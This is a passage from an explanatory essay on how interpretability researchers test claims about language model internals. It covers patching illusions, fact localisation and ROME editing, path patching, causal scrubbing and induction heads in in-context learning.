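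The deeper disagreement is about whether "illusion" is the right word. The MLP might play no part in the task, or it might contain two directions that both carry the signal and normally cancel out. Patching the whole layer can't distinguish these possibilities. Wu and colleagues see such cancellation as an ordinary part of how networks represent information, while Makelov and colleagues think exact cancellation is unlikely to be common. Their best evidence is that they could find an even more effective direction in the layer after replacing its weights with random numbers, which suggests that a successful patch reveals very little about what the layer learned. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, later became a co-author of the published version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024).

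In an argument by elimination, a patch of this kind can wrongly put an excluded layer back on the list of rivals. Testing small parts can cause the opposite mistake. Wu and colleagues looked for the same position signal in the attention heads of layer 8. Patching a direction in the layer's combined attention output changed the answer as predicted in about 48% of cases, but patching a single head never did. They conclude that the heads carry the signal jointly. However, individual heads may shift the logits by too little to change the answer, and this measure only counts shifts large enough to do so.

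### Where does a language model store facts?

Meng, Bau and colleagues argued in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) that middle MLP layers recall facts while the model processes the subject of the sentence. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching that adds noise to the subject and then restores clean activations. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to "The Space Needle" lowers that probability to 0.001. Restoring the outputs of middle MLP layers at the subject's last token tends to bring back much of the lost probability.

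This is direct evidence that those activations are sufficient, in a noisy context, to recover the answer. Concluding that the model stores the fact in those layers and nowhere else requires an argument by elimination, because the evidence against other places is that restoring them had less effect. The problem in the "Nobel Peace" example also applies here. An MLP layer's clean output depends on everything that earlier layers did, so it might pass on a fact that the model had already retrieved.

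The evidence for the middle layers also depends on the method. Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of prompts. When they swapped one landmark for another instead of adding noise, the peak in the middle layers was between a fifth and a half as high. Meng and colleagues had restored several adjacent layers at once. Zhang and Nanda found that restoring three, five or ten layers together had a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects of restoring them one at a time, and that the single-layer peak was fairly weak. The layers may work together, in which case the result applies to the group rather than to the layer at its centre.

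Even the apparent importance of the subject's last token depended partly on the metric. When Zhang and Nanda swapped landmarks and measured probability, the total effect at that token was 4.33 times the effect at the subject's middle tokens. When they measured the logit difference instead, it was only 1.22 times.

Meng and colleagues had a second line of evidence. They developed an editing method, ROME, that changes a fact by adding a simple matrix to the output weights W of one MLP layer:

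W′ = W + abᵀ

For an activation x, this adds (b·x)a to the layer's output. The vector b makes the change large for the chosen subject, and a pushes the model towards the new answer. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* reports that editing worked best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, which matched the tracing results and seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

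In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the match held for individual facts. They traced 652 facts in the 28-layer model GPT-J and edited each fact at several layers. If editing works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best where tracing finds that fact. At layer 6, the usual place for edits in this model, the correlation between tracing results and editing success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%.

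Edits achieved 99% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and making the model recall them from noisy prompts, using four editing methods. Tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variance.

These results undermine the use of successful edits to confirm what tracing finds. A successful edit shows that changing a layer is sufficient to make the model give a new answer, which is true of many layers whether or not they supplied the old one. The results don't show that tracing finds the wrong places. Hase and colleagues think it shows where the model carries factual information during a run, which is a different question from where an edit will succeed.

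Makelov and colleagues suggest that an edit might work by opening a route that the model doesn't normally use, as the misleading patch does in the three-value network. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit has nearly the same effect as an intervention on a single direction, and this intervention relies on dimensions that the output matrix ignores. When they removed those dimensions, the editing score fell below 0.001.

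Later research gives attention heads a larger role. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, summarise an account that several groups developed from 2023 on. In this account, early attention layers gather the words of a name at its last token, MLP layers add facts about the named thing, and later attention moves the relevant fact to the end of the prompt. If the prompt mentions the relation after the name, later attention and MLP layers can also supply the fact. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Chughtai and colleagues (2024) for the finding that several such mechanisms add their contributions together. When contributions add in this way, a strong effect in the MLP layers is no reason to exclude attention.

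The simpler view has persisted. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) still locates factual recall primarily in MLP layers, and *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) describes causal tracing as a central framework for interpreting models. The tracing pattern is worth taking seriously because *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also found it in four newer models. Two of these are diffusion models, which fill in masked words instead of writing strictly from left to right. All four had an early site at the subject's last token, mainly in the MLP layers, and a late site at the answer's position, mainly in attention. Knocking out MLP layers supported the early site, but two of the models, Qwen and Dream, also had a smaller contribution from early attention.

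Hochman and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether a fact has a single location, using 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they found the earliest layer after which the model could answer "German" with no further processing of the name. On average, this was around layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen. They then searched for a small set of layers that could produce "German" while all the other layers up to that point received activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English.

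The models usually needed several layers but not all of them. The average path had 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the initial embedding, and 79% of Qwen's paths skipped at least one layer. When the researchers continued the search into deeper layers, they found a different working path for 80% of the prompts in Llama and 83% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended around layers 14 and 18. For about a third of prompts, the researchers could join the start of one path to the end of the other.

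This is the OR network on a larger scale. The model may need a layer on one path that it can do without on another, so showing that the layer is dispensable doesn't rule out that the model can retrieve the fact there. Hochman and colleagues call the view that specific MLP layers store facts "simplistic and misleading". Their experiments support this criticism for single layers, but they patched whole layers, each containing both attention and an MLP, so the results can't show how the work is divided between the two. It is also unclear whether the models normally use the alternative paths or do so only when an experiment blocks the shorter ones.

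## How can a whole explanation be tested, including its claim that nothing else matters?

If a few heads produce a behaviour and nothing else matters, the model should behave as before when a researcher replaces the activations of every other part, all at once, with activations from an unrelated sentence. Path patching and causal scrubbing both test this prediction. Removing components one at a time can miss an important head if a backup compensates for its loss. When all the other parts are replaced together, a backup outside the explanation has activations from the unrelated sentence, so it can't supply the right name.

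### Patching one connection

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find out how heads in GPT-2 small affect one another. Suppose a researcher suspects that S-inhibition head 8.6 (the sender) steers name mover 9.9 (the receiver) by changing its query, the vector that determines where it attends. The test takes three steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on one with three unrelated names, and store every head's output from both runs.
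2. Run the original sentence again, but give head 8.6 its output from the altered sentence and hold all the other heads before 9.9 at their original outputs. Record the query that head 9.9 now computes.
3. Run the original sentence once more, replace only head 9.9's query with the recorded one, and let everything after it respond as usual.

If the logit difference falls, head 8.6 affects the answer through head 9.9's query. Ordinary activation patching of head 8.6 would mix this effect with the head's effects through every other later head. Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers respond in step 2, so they count a connection as direct if it passes through no other head. Later heads can still compensate in step 3, unless the receiver is the final logits, which have nothing after them.

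A small invented network shows how direct and indirect effects add up. It has two layers, f₀ and f₁, and a residual stream:

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

Let f₀ double its input and f₁ square its input. For x = 1, the output is 3² + 2 + 1 = 12. Patching f₀ with 4, its output for x = 2, raises the network's output by 18, to 30. Patching only the connection from f₀ to the output raises it by 2, and patching only the connection from f₀ to f₁ raises it by 16. Measuring only the direct effect of f₀ would therefore greatly underestimate its total effect.

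### Testing a set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single connections to complete hypotheses. A hypothesis is a list of the paths from input to output that matter for a behaviour, and it implies that all other paths don't. To test it, they rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. The invented network has four paths:

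f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

In a normal run, the four copies of the input are the same. The test gives the original input to the paths on the list and a different input to all the others. For example, if the hypothesis is that f₁ makes no use of f₀, only x₃ changes. With an original input of 1 and an alternative of 2, the output becomes 28 instead of 12, so the hypothesis leaves an effect of 16 unexplained.

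They average this unexplained effect over many pairs of inputs and compare it with the average total effect, which is how much the output changes when every path gets the alternative input:

proportion explained = 1 − (average unexplained effect / average total effect)

For this one pair, the total effect is 42 − 12 = 30, so the hypothesis explains 47% of it. A hypothesis that no path matters scores 0%, and one that every path matters scores 100% by definition, so a high score is informative only if the hypothesis lists few paths. GPT-2 small has about 10¹⁷ paths even ignoring token positions, since in each block a path can go through one attention head or none, and then through the MLP or around it.

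Patching a connection between two heads changes every path that uses that connection. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, introduced a search method that isolates whole paths, from the input embedding to the output logits. It changes the signals passed along one path, either removing the path's effect or replacing it with the effect it would have on another input. The method recovered the known circuit for indirect object identification. Replacement worked better than removal in GPT-2 small, but the two did not differ significantly in Qwen2.5.

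### How much did the simple account of induction explain?

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the standard account of induction on a language model with two attention layers of eight heads each and no MLPs. In that account, a previous-token head in the first layer records which token came before each position. An induction head in the second layer then uses this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. Attention patterns suggested that head 0.0 was the previous-token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 were the induction heads.

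Their first hypothesis was that an induction head gets its query and the information it copies straight from the token embeddings, and its key only through head 0.0. They tested this on 100,000 passages of web text. A score of 0% meant the hypothesis was no better than ignoring the induction heads, and 100% meant the model's loss stayed the same on every token.

| Version of the account | What it adds | Proportion explained |
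|---|---|---|
| Initial | – | 28.2% |
| Positional | What first-layer heads contribute when they attend to their own position, and, for the key, to the token before the one copied | 48.6% |
| Long | Matching on up to three recent tokens instead of one | 55.2% |
| Final | Attending to a token because of what it is, whatever came before it | 73.5% |

The researchers found the last addition by looking at individual tokens where the altered model did worse or better than the original. The altered model did worse on words such as "Newport" when they had already appeared in the passage. They concluded that head 1.5 also "parrots", meaning it treats any earlier word as likely to come up again, even without a matching context. In one passage, the original model had read "Newport Folk" and predicted "Folk" after the next "Newport", but the next word was "Jazz". The altered model did better on "Jazz"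 because it was worse at induction.

The simple account described a real mechanism, but its claim that nothing else mattered was badly wrong. Even the final version left more than a quarter of the effect unexplained. Attention patterns had made head 0.0 look like the obvious source of the key, and only the test showed how much the other first-layer heads contributed.

The result also depends on which alternative inputs are used. In another experiment, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the model GPT-2 small on prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which it usually completes with a number. Adding noise to the input of head 5.6 lowered the probability of a number from 88.1% to 82.5%, but giving the head a different number left it at 88.0%. Head 6.1 behaved the same way. These two heads may recognise that the prompt contains a number, but they don't seem to affect which number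 the model predicts. Because every alternative input was also a number, the researchers could rule out a role in choosing the number without ruling out a role in recognising that the prompt contains one.

### Enough isn't the same as everything

In the same task, a hypothesis that only two of the 144 heads mattered recovered 72.8% of the loss, and one with eight heads recovered 98.0%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that their score measures whether a set of paths is sufficient, not whether it is complete. The 98.0% score therefore does not show that the other 136 heads contribute almost nothing.

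They give the example of a model that decides by majority vote among identical components. If there are three and components 1 and 2 get the original input, their votes decide the result whatever input component 3 gets, so the hypothesis that only 1 and 2 matter scores 100%. The hypotheses that only 1 and 3 matter and that only 2 and 3 matter also score 100%, so three perfect explanations disagree about which component is irrelevant.

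This is a serious gap in an argument by elimination. A perfect score shows that the model can do the task without correct information in the other components, but not that those components lack the function. The name movers and their backups are a likely place for the test to miss a component that has the function, since several heads can write the same name to the residual stream.

Components that cancel each other cause a related problem. If one component adds 2 to the logit difference and another subtracts 2, replacing both together may change nothing, even though each affects the answer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues deliberately treat sets of paths that roughly cancel as unimportant. This is reasonable for a compact account of the model's behaviour, but it doesn't justify claiming that the components do nothing. They may also fail to cancel on other kinds of text.

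### Testing what each part means

Path patching tests where information travels but not what the information is. A more general method, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, came out in 2022. Redwood is an AI safety organisation, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also worked there. In this method, a hypothesis has three parts:

- a graph G of the model's computation, whose nodes might be heads or layers
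- a simpler graph I, the interpretation, whose nodes compute things a person can understand
- a map c that assigns each node of I to the node of G that supposedly does its job

Any node of G with nothing assigned to it is supposed to be irrelevant.

Redwood Research illustrates this with a model that takes three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks whether the second is, and D outputs whether at least one check succeeded. Under this hypothesis, component C and the third number are irrelevant.

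The algorithm works backwards from the output. Whenever it needs an activation, it draws a random input on which that activation should have the same meaning. Suppose the original input is (5, 6, 7):

| Component | What the new input has to match | Input drawn |
|---|---|---|
| D | (5, 6, 7), on whether either of the first two numbers is above 3 | (8, 0, 4) |
| A | (8, 0, 4), on whether the first number is above 3 | (4, 2, 1) |
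| B | (8, 0, 4), on whether the second number is above 3 | (1, 2, 9) |
| C | Nothing | (0, 7, 2) |

The algorithm then runs A with a first number of 4 and B with a second number of 2. It draws the numbers that A and B supposedly do not use from further random inputs. D combines the results with C's activation for (0, 7, 2). Almost none of the original input remains, but if the hypothesis is right, D's output should still indicate that one of the checks succeeded.

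Suppose the model really checks whether the first two numbers add up to more than 7. It would give the same answer as the hypothesis on both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). But in the scrubbed run the two numbers are 4 and 2, which add up to 6, so the answer changes. Over many random draws, such changes raise the model's loss.

The score is the share of the loss recovered:

(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

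L_model is the loss of the intact model, L_scrubbed is the loss after all the replacements, and L_random is the loss when the correct answers are shuffled. Path patching is the special case of causal scrubbing in which the hypothesis is only about which paths matter. It needs two inputs per run, whereas causal scrubbing in general can need dozens, and in the worst case its computation grows exponentially with the size of the interpretation.

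### Balanced parentheses

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues applied the method to a small transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model has three layers with two heads each and correctly classified 99.99% of the strings they used.

A string is balanced if it passes two tests. It must have equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and, reading from right to left, the opening ones must never outnumber the closing ones. Earlier work had suggested that heads 1.0 and 2.0 report the result of the count and that head 2.1 reports the other test. The researchers started with this claim and then made it more accurate or more detailed:

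| Hypothesis | Loss | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 report the count, and head 2.1 reports the other test | 0.52 | 88% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 93% |
| As above, with details of how heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information | 0.53 | 88% |
| As in the second row, with details of how head 2.1 gets its information | 0.68 | 84% |
| Both sets of details | 1.22 | 72% |

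The intact model's loss was 0.0003, and shuffling the answers raised it to 4.30. As the hypothesis became more detailed, it allowed more replacements and the score fell. The last version combined up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

The hypothesis in the first row omits a check that heads 1.0 and 2.0 seem to make, but Chan and colleagues note that a score of 88% would not have revealed the omission. This is because the count alone usually gives the same result as the count plus the extra check.

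Another comparison is more worrying for arguments by elimination. In an early version of the detailed hypothesis, which also scored 88%, heads 1.0 and 2.0 rely on head 0.0 to measure the proportion of opening parentheses. When the researchers treated head 0.0 as irrelevant to those two heads, the score was still 84%. They consider the difference significant, and it does favour the claim that head 0.0 matters. But someone who tested only the second version could easily have concluded that head 0.0 was irrelevant to them.

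For induction, Redwood used web text on which the mechanism was likely to help. The simple account recovered 35% of the loss. This rose to 86% when the researchers let the head match three tokens, allowed more information from the current position and added three heads that attend to repeated tokens. These figures can't be compared directly with the 73.5% from path patching, because the two experiments used different texts and measures. But both found that the simple account left out most of what the heads were using.

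### Why can a false hypothesis score well?

Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two algorithms that compute the same values at every point the hypothesis mentions. If a researcher treats a block of the model as a single node that sorts a list, the test gives the same result whether the block uses quicksort or mergesort. To tell them apart, the researcher has to divide the node into the steps of one algorithm, whose intermediate results differ from the other's.

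Even then, the test uses the interpretation only to decide which activations can replace one another. Two hypotheses that allow the same replacements always get the same score. In Wang and colleagues' sentences, the name that occurs twice is also the subject of the last clause. A head that detects repetition and one that detects the subject would divide these sentences the same way, so a hypothesis that describes the head wrongly could score as well as one that describes it correctly. Redwood acknowledges this limitation. A researcher can get around it by adding sentences that the two heads would divide differently, but only after thinking of the rival description.

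Errors can also cancel out. Suppose a model has to add a digit n to a number s, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, but its answer, n + s + 1, is always one too high. A researcher wrongly believes that the model ignores s. Scrubbing then replaces s with a random value:

| What happens to s | Chance | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 50% | 1 |
| Changes from 1 to 0 | 25% | 0 |
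| Changes from 0 to 1 | 25% | 2 |

The average error is still 1, so the false hypothesis gets a perfect score even though half of the answers have changed. Comparing the answers one by one would reveal the problem, which is why Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues usually measure the size of the change on each input before averaging. They point out that the score Wang and colleagues used for their circuit, a difference between two averages, has the same weakness.

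Chan and colleagues compared averages because part of what a model does is noise, and a measure based on each individual answer would require explaining the noise too. Comparing averages makes sense if the aim is to explain why the model performs well on average. The claim that a component has no role in the computation is stronger, and a test of it shouldn't let a harmful change on one input cancel out a helpful change on another.

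Leaving out components that lower the right answer's score can cause a similar error. Redwood gives the negative name movers as an example. An explanation that omits them makes the name movers look more effective than they are. This can offset the omission of other components that help, so the explanation still scores well.

Scrubbing can improve performance by breaking up correlated noise. In the parentheses model, one version of Chan and colleagues' hypothesis about head 2.1 recovered 77% of the loss. The score rose to 81% when they added the claim that one of the head's inputs, the output of the second attention layer, could come from a random string at each position. Independent replacements may partly average out, so that the model receives less interference than usual. A higher score after a researcher declares another part irrelevant therefore isn't proof that the part was irrelevant.

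Redwood describes explanations of networks as defeasible, meaning that a later argument can overturn them, and never claimed that a good score proves a hypothesis. In a comment a few months after publication, co-author Buck Shlegeris regretted having thought the scores' meaning was clear, adding "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of 95% would have inclined Shlegeris to believe an explanation, but the actual results suggested that the explanations were only partly correct, and it was unclear how useful a partly correct explanation is.

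Shlegeris later wrote that the main contribution of the causal scrubbing work was negative. It showed that induction heads weren't the simple circuit many people described, and it produced only "mediocre results" for indirect object identification. This helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability. Shlegeris doubts that anyone has produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and suspects that researchers neglected causal scrubbing partly because it made their explanations look bad. Someone pointed out in reply that the method has worked fairly well on very small models, including ones trained on modular arithmetic.

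### Letting an adversary add to the hypothesis

As a remedy, Redwood proposes letting an opponent add details to a hypothesis and seeing whether the score changes. The combined hypothesis allows a replacement only if both the original and the opponent's version allow it. If the original already included everything important, the added details should barely change the score.

Suppose a researcher proposes that the name movers produce the answer "Mary" and leaves out the negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10. The opponent adds these heads to the proposal, so they must now keep their normal relation to the sentence. Because they lower Mary's score, adding them changes the loss and reveals the omission. The opponent only has to show that something outside the researcher's description of the name movers matters, not that the description is wrong.

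This is a good way to test the list of candidates in an argument by elimination because it gives someone a reason to look for unlisted rivals, though they may not find them. A technical problem also remains unsolved. Researchers often rewrite a model's graph before they test it, for example by splitting a head's output into two directions, and two people may split the same head in ways that no single graph can combine. Chan and colleagues call the freedom to make such rewrites one of the biggest theoretical problems with their approach.

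### A common theory

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, provide a theory that covers activation patching, path patching and causal scrubbing. Its central idea is that a simple algorithm H correctly describes a network L if interventions on the two have matching effects. Let τ translate states of the network into states of the algorithm, and let i be an intervention on the network and i′ the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. For every input and every intervention the theory allows, the following should hold:

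τ(L after i) = H after i′

So a researcher should get the same result by changing the network and translating the outcome as by translating first and changing the algorithm.

For example, suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one component stores the sum of the first two. On the input 1, 2, 3, the component should store 3 and the network should output 6. If a researcher then replaces the component's activation with its activation from a run on 4, 5, 6, which should store 9, the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. This operation, called an interchange intervention, is activation patching with an exact prediction of the result.

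Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues contrast interchange interventions with their own approach, in which they change the paths that supposedly don't matter and expect the output to stay the same. An interchange intervention changes a component that supposedly does matter, and the researcher uses the component's proposed role to predict the new output. This is better evidence for the role, because a component that merely disturbs the answer is unlikely to produce exactly 12.

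In a strict version of the theory, the claim that nothing else matters means that changing a part the explanation leaves out corresponds to no change in the simple algorithm. The output must therefore stay the same whatever values that part takes. No experiment can try every value. Path patching and causal scrubbing try values from other inputs, usually for all the supposedly irrelevant parts at once, so they can miss a combination that would change the answer.

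### Can the unused parts be removed in any combination?

In May 2026, researchers led by the company Goodfire published a method that searches for such combinations (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*). The method divides a model's weights, rather than its activations, into parts. The researchers write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices, called subcomponents, and train the decomposition so that the model needs as few of them as possible for each input.

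For each subcomponent and each token, a second network estimates an importance g between 0 and 1. The researchers then multiply the subcomponent by a number m between g and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent must stay unchanged. If g is 0, the subcomponent is supposedly unused, so removing all or part of it should hardly change the model's predictions. This must be true for every combination of supposedly unused subcomponents.

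The requirement covers components that cancel each other out. If one part adds 2 to a logit and another subtracts 2, removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the logit. Both would appear unused in a test that removes everything at once, whereas Braun and colleagues would count both as important.

The researchers decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents they allowed for, 9,972 were in use, and on average only 205 mattered at any one token. The model supposedly doesn't need the other 9,800 or so at that token, but they are far too many to test in every combination. The researchers therefore tested random combinations and used an optimiser to search for the most damaging ones.

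Random combinations did fairly little harm, raising the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.84. The harm from the optimiser's combinations depended on how long it searched. The researchers measured it by KL divergence, which is 0 when the altered model's predictions match the original's:

| Steps of search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

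After 20 steps, the altered model still wrote text that wasn't complete nonsense. After 160 steps, its predictions bore little relation to the original's. So the claim that the other parts don't matter is roughly true for typical combinations and false for the worst ones. Braun and colleagues argue that an explanation needn't completely resist such a search to be a good one. With thousands of parts to adjust, an optimiser may be able to combine tiny effects that would never line up in normal use. But there is no agreed number of steps after which a failure stops counting against the explanation, and the choice greatly affects the verdict.

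The researchers also looked for the subcomponents behind single predictions, such as "her" after "The princess lost". They were left with 150 subcomponents when they required the result to withstand adversarial removal. Without that requirement, the search produced much smaller graphs that looked easy to interpret but left out parts the model needed. Those graphs often did better on the task than the model itself, with accuracy close to 100%, which is a warning sign because they are meant to reproduce the model's behaviour. The graph with 150 subcomponents also had this fault to some extent. Keeping only those subcomponents raised the probability of "her" from 0.586 in the original model to 1.000.

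Braun and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers identify a circuit by switching off the rest of a model without using an adversary, and they think a large fraction of existing research does this. They demonstrated the problem in one small model and didn't retest the published circuits, so it is still unknown how many of those circuits exclude components that matter.

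## Are induction heads the source of in-context learning?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to improve its predictions using the text in its input, without any change to its parameters. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might account for most of this ability in large transformers. Part of their case for the smallest models was an argument by elimination.

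Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads, which complete A B … A with B, by testing each head on a sequence of random tokens repeated several times. To qualify, a head must attend to the token that came after the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, a head can't pass the test by relying on which words usually go together.

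This definition covers more than one mechanism. The usual one relies on a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues also saw signs in GPT-2 of another, in which an earlier head passes on the position of the current token's previous occurrence and the induction head attends to the position right after it.

### Two abilities with the same name

Given the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model should answer "Cairo". Most researchers use "in-context learning" to mean this kind of few-shot learning, which they measure by accuracy on many such tasks.

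Olsson and colleagues measured how much easier prediction becomes further into a text. If L_t is the average loss on the t-th token, their score, written so that higher is better, is

L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

A score of 0.4 means the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" prefers this measure because it is more general and doesn't depend on a choice of tasks, but acknowledges that it doesn't isolate any specific behaviour.

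Induction improves this score because names and phrases often recur in a text, but it is harder to see how copying could produce "Cairo", which isn't in the prompt.

### The argument for two-layer models

The argument by elimination concerns a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. Apart from the effect of normalisation, the logits after token x_t are

D(x_t) + Σ H_h(x₁, …, x_t)

where H_h is the contribution of head h, and D is the direct path from the current token's embedding to the output. D depends only on the current token, so any benefit from earlier text must come through the attention heads. This step relies only on the architecture, and it is sound.

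The argument needs another step to get from attention heads to induction heads. Olsson and colleagues write that "there doesn't seem to really be an alternative mechanism", and in a footnote they consider one rival, basic copying heads, which attend to an earlier token and raise that same token's logit regardless of which token preceded it. They reject these because one-layer models also have basic copying heads but never show the large improvement in the score, and because induction heads "just seem conceptually more powerful".

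The premise that in-context learning requires the function is true if the function is bringing in information from earlier tokens. But the conclusion is about the narrower function of matching and copying, and nothing in the architecture shows that the loss could fall only through matching and copying.

The list of candidates is also very short. These models have 12 heads per layer, so there are 144 ways to pair a first-layer head with a second-layer head, and the first can affect the second's queries, keys or values. Comparing them with a one-layer model can't exclude any of these combinations, because a one-layer model has none of them.

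The comparison is better evidence against basic copying heads, but it isn't decisive. A copying head with another layer below it might copy more useful tokens. An induction head can also do basic copying, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found for one head in a similar model, so basic copying could still be part of the explanation even if the heads that only copy are ruled out.

The argument concludes only that induction heads are the "primary driver" of in-context learning in very small models, so it doesn't need to assume that a single component produces all of it. Olsson and colleagues rated their whole argument from mechanism, including this passage, as weak evidence that induction heads supply most in-context learning even in small attention-only models.

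### Removing the heads

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports much stronger evidence from ablation. It runs each small model once and stores the attention patterns, then runs the model again with one head's output set to zero and every pattern held at its stored value. This stops later heads from redirecting their attention to compensate. In a model without MLPs, the ablation removes exactly the terms that pass through the head, apart from the effect of normalisation.

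Induction heads produced almost all of the in-context learning in the small attention-only models. This confirms the conclusion of the argument by elimination without relying on a list of alternative explanations.

However, the method favours the last head in a chain. A previous-token head helps mainly by determining where an induction head attends, and freezing the attention patterns preserves that help when the previous-token head is removed. The previous-token head would therefore tend to look unimportant in this test, although the induction head depends on it.

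Ablating most of the other heads increased the score. Olsson and colleagues suggest that some tokens can be predicted both from context and by other means, so damaging the other means leaves more room for context to improve the prediction. A higher score therefore doesn't always mean that a model predicts better.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports one unexplained exception. In a six-layer attention-only model, a head that wasn't an induction head developed late in training, and removing it affected predictions in much the same way as undoing the change that occurs when induction heads form. So even for a model without MLPs, the list of candidate sources of in-context learning had omitted a possible alternative to induction heads.

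### From small models to large ones

The case for large models rested on other evidence. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters. In every model with more than one layer, the in-context learning score rose abruptly early in training. The rise typically happened between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens and took the score from below 0.15 to about 0.4. Induction heads formed in the same period.

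To test whether this was a coincidence, they changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at position j with the one before it:

k_j′ = σ(α)·k_j + (1 − σ(α))·k_{j−1}

The model learns α, and σ keeps the weight between 0 and 1. This lets a head match on the preceding token without help from another layer. One-layer models with this change showed the improvement that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. The experiment shows that induction is enough for a large improvement, but it doesn't show that larger models use only induction.

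"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" describes induction heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that do more than copy repeated text. One attended to the corresponding word in a translation. Another, given lines such as "March snake: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type, such as a month followed by an animal. These examples make it plausible that induction heads contribute to few-shot learning, but they don't show how much.

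Overall, they graded their evidence as follows:

| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads supply some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They supply most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports no ablations for the large models, partly because of the computing required. A complete set takes about 21 times as much computing for a model ten times the size. The paper describes one alternative explanation as the most compelling: other mechanisms involving heads in several layers might form at the same time as induction heads and together matter more for in-context learning.

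### Function vector heads

Between 2023 and 2024, Todd and colleagues and Hendel and colleagues published evidence for a different mechanism, in which a model forms a compact representation of the task its examples demonstrate. Researchers can extract this representation, called a function vector, by adding up the outputs of certain heads. Inserting a function vector for antonyms into a prompt that contains no examples can make the model give antonyms. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) describes how to extract such a vector from a single prompt. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that adding a function vector to Gemma 2 2B raised its accuracy on patterns of the form ABA from 1% to 86% without any examples, while random vectors of the same length lowered it to 0.5%.

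Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the heads that produce these vectors with induction heads in 12 models, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head on each task in three steps:

1. Average the head's output over normal prompts for the task, each with ten examples.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
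3. Replace the head's output on a shuffled prompt with the average, and record how much the probability of the right answer rises.

This is activation patching with an average activation. They defined function vector heads as the top 2% of heads by this score, and induction heads as the top 2% by prefix matching. In seven of the models the two groups had no heads in common, and in the other five they overlapped by only 5% to 15%. But the scores were correlated. In most models, the heads in each group ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other group's score.

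That correlation can make induction heads look more important in ablations than they are. When Yin and Steinhardt replaced the outputs of the top induction heads with their averages, few-shot accuracy fell by more than when they did the same to random heads. They then repeated the experiment but spared the top 2% of function vector heads. In models with over 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

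By contrast, in models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected the loss measure, L₅₀ − L₅₀₀, more than removing function vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. The effects on few-shot accuracy also depended on model size, and were similar for both kinds of head in the smallest model.

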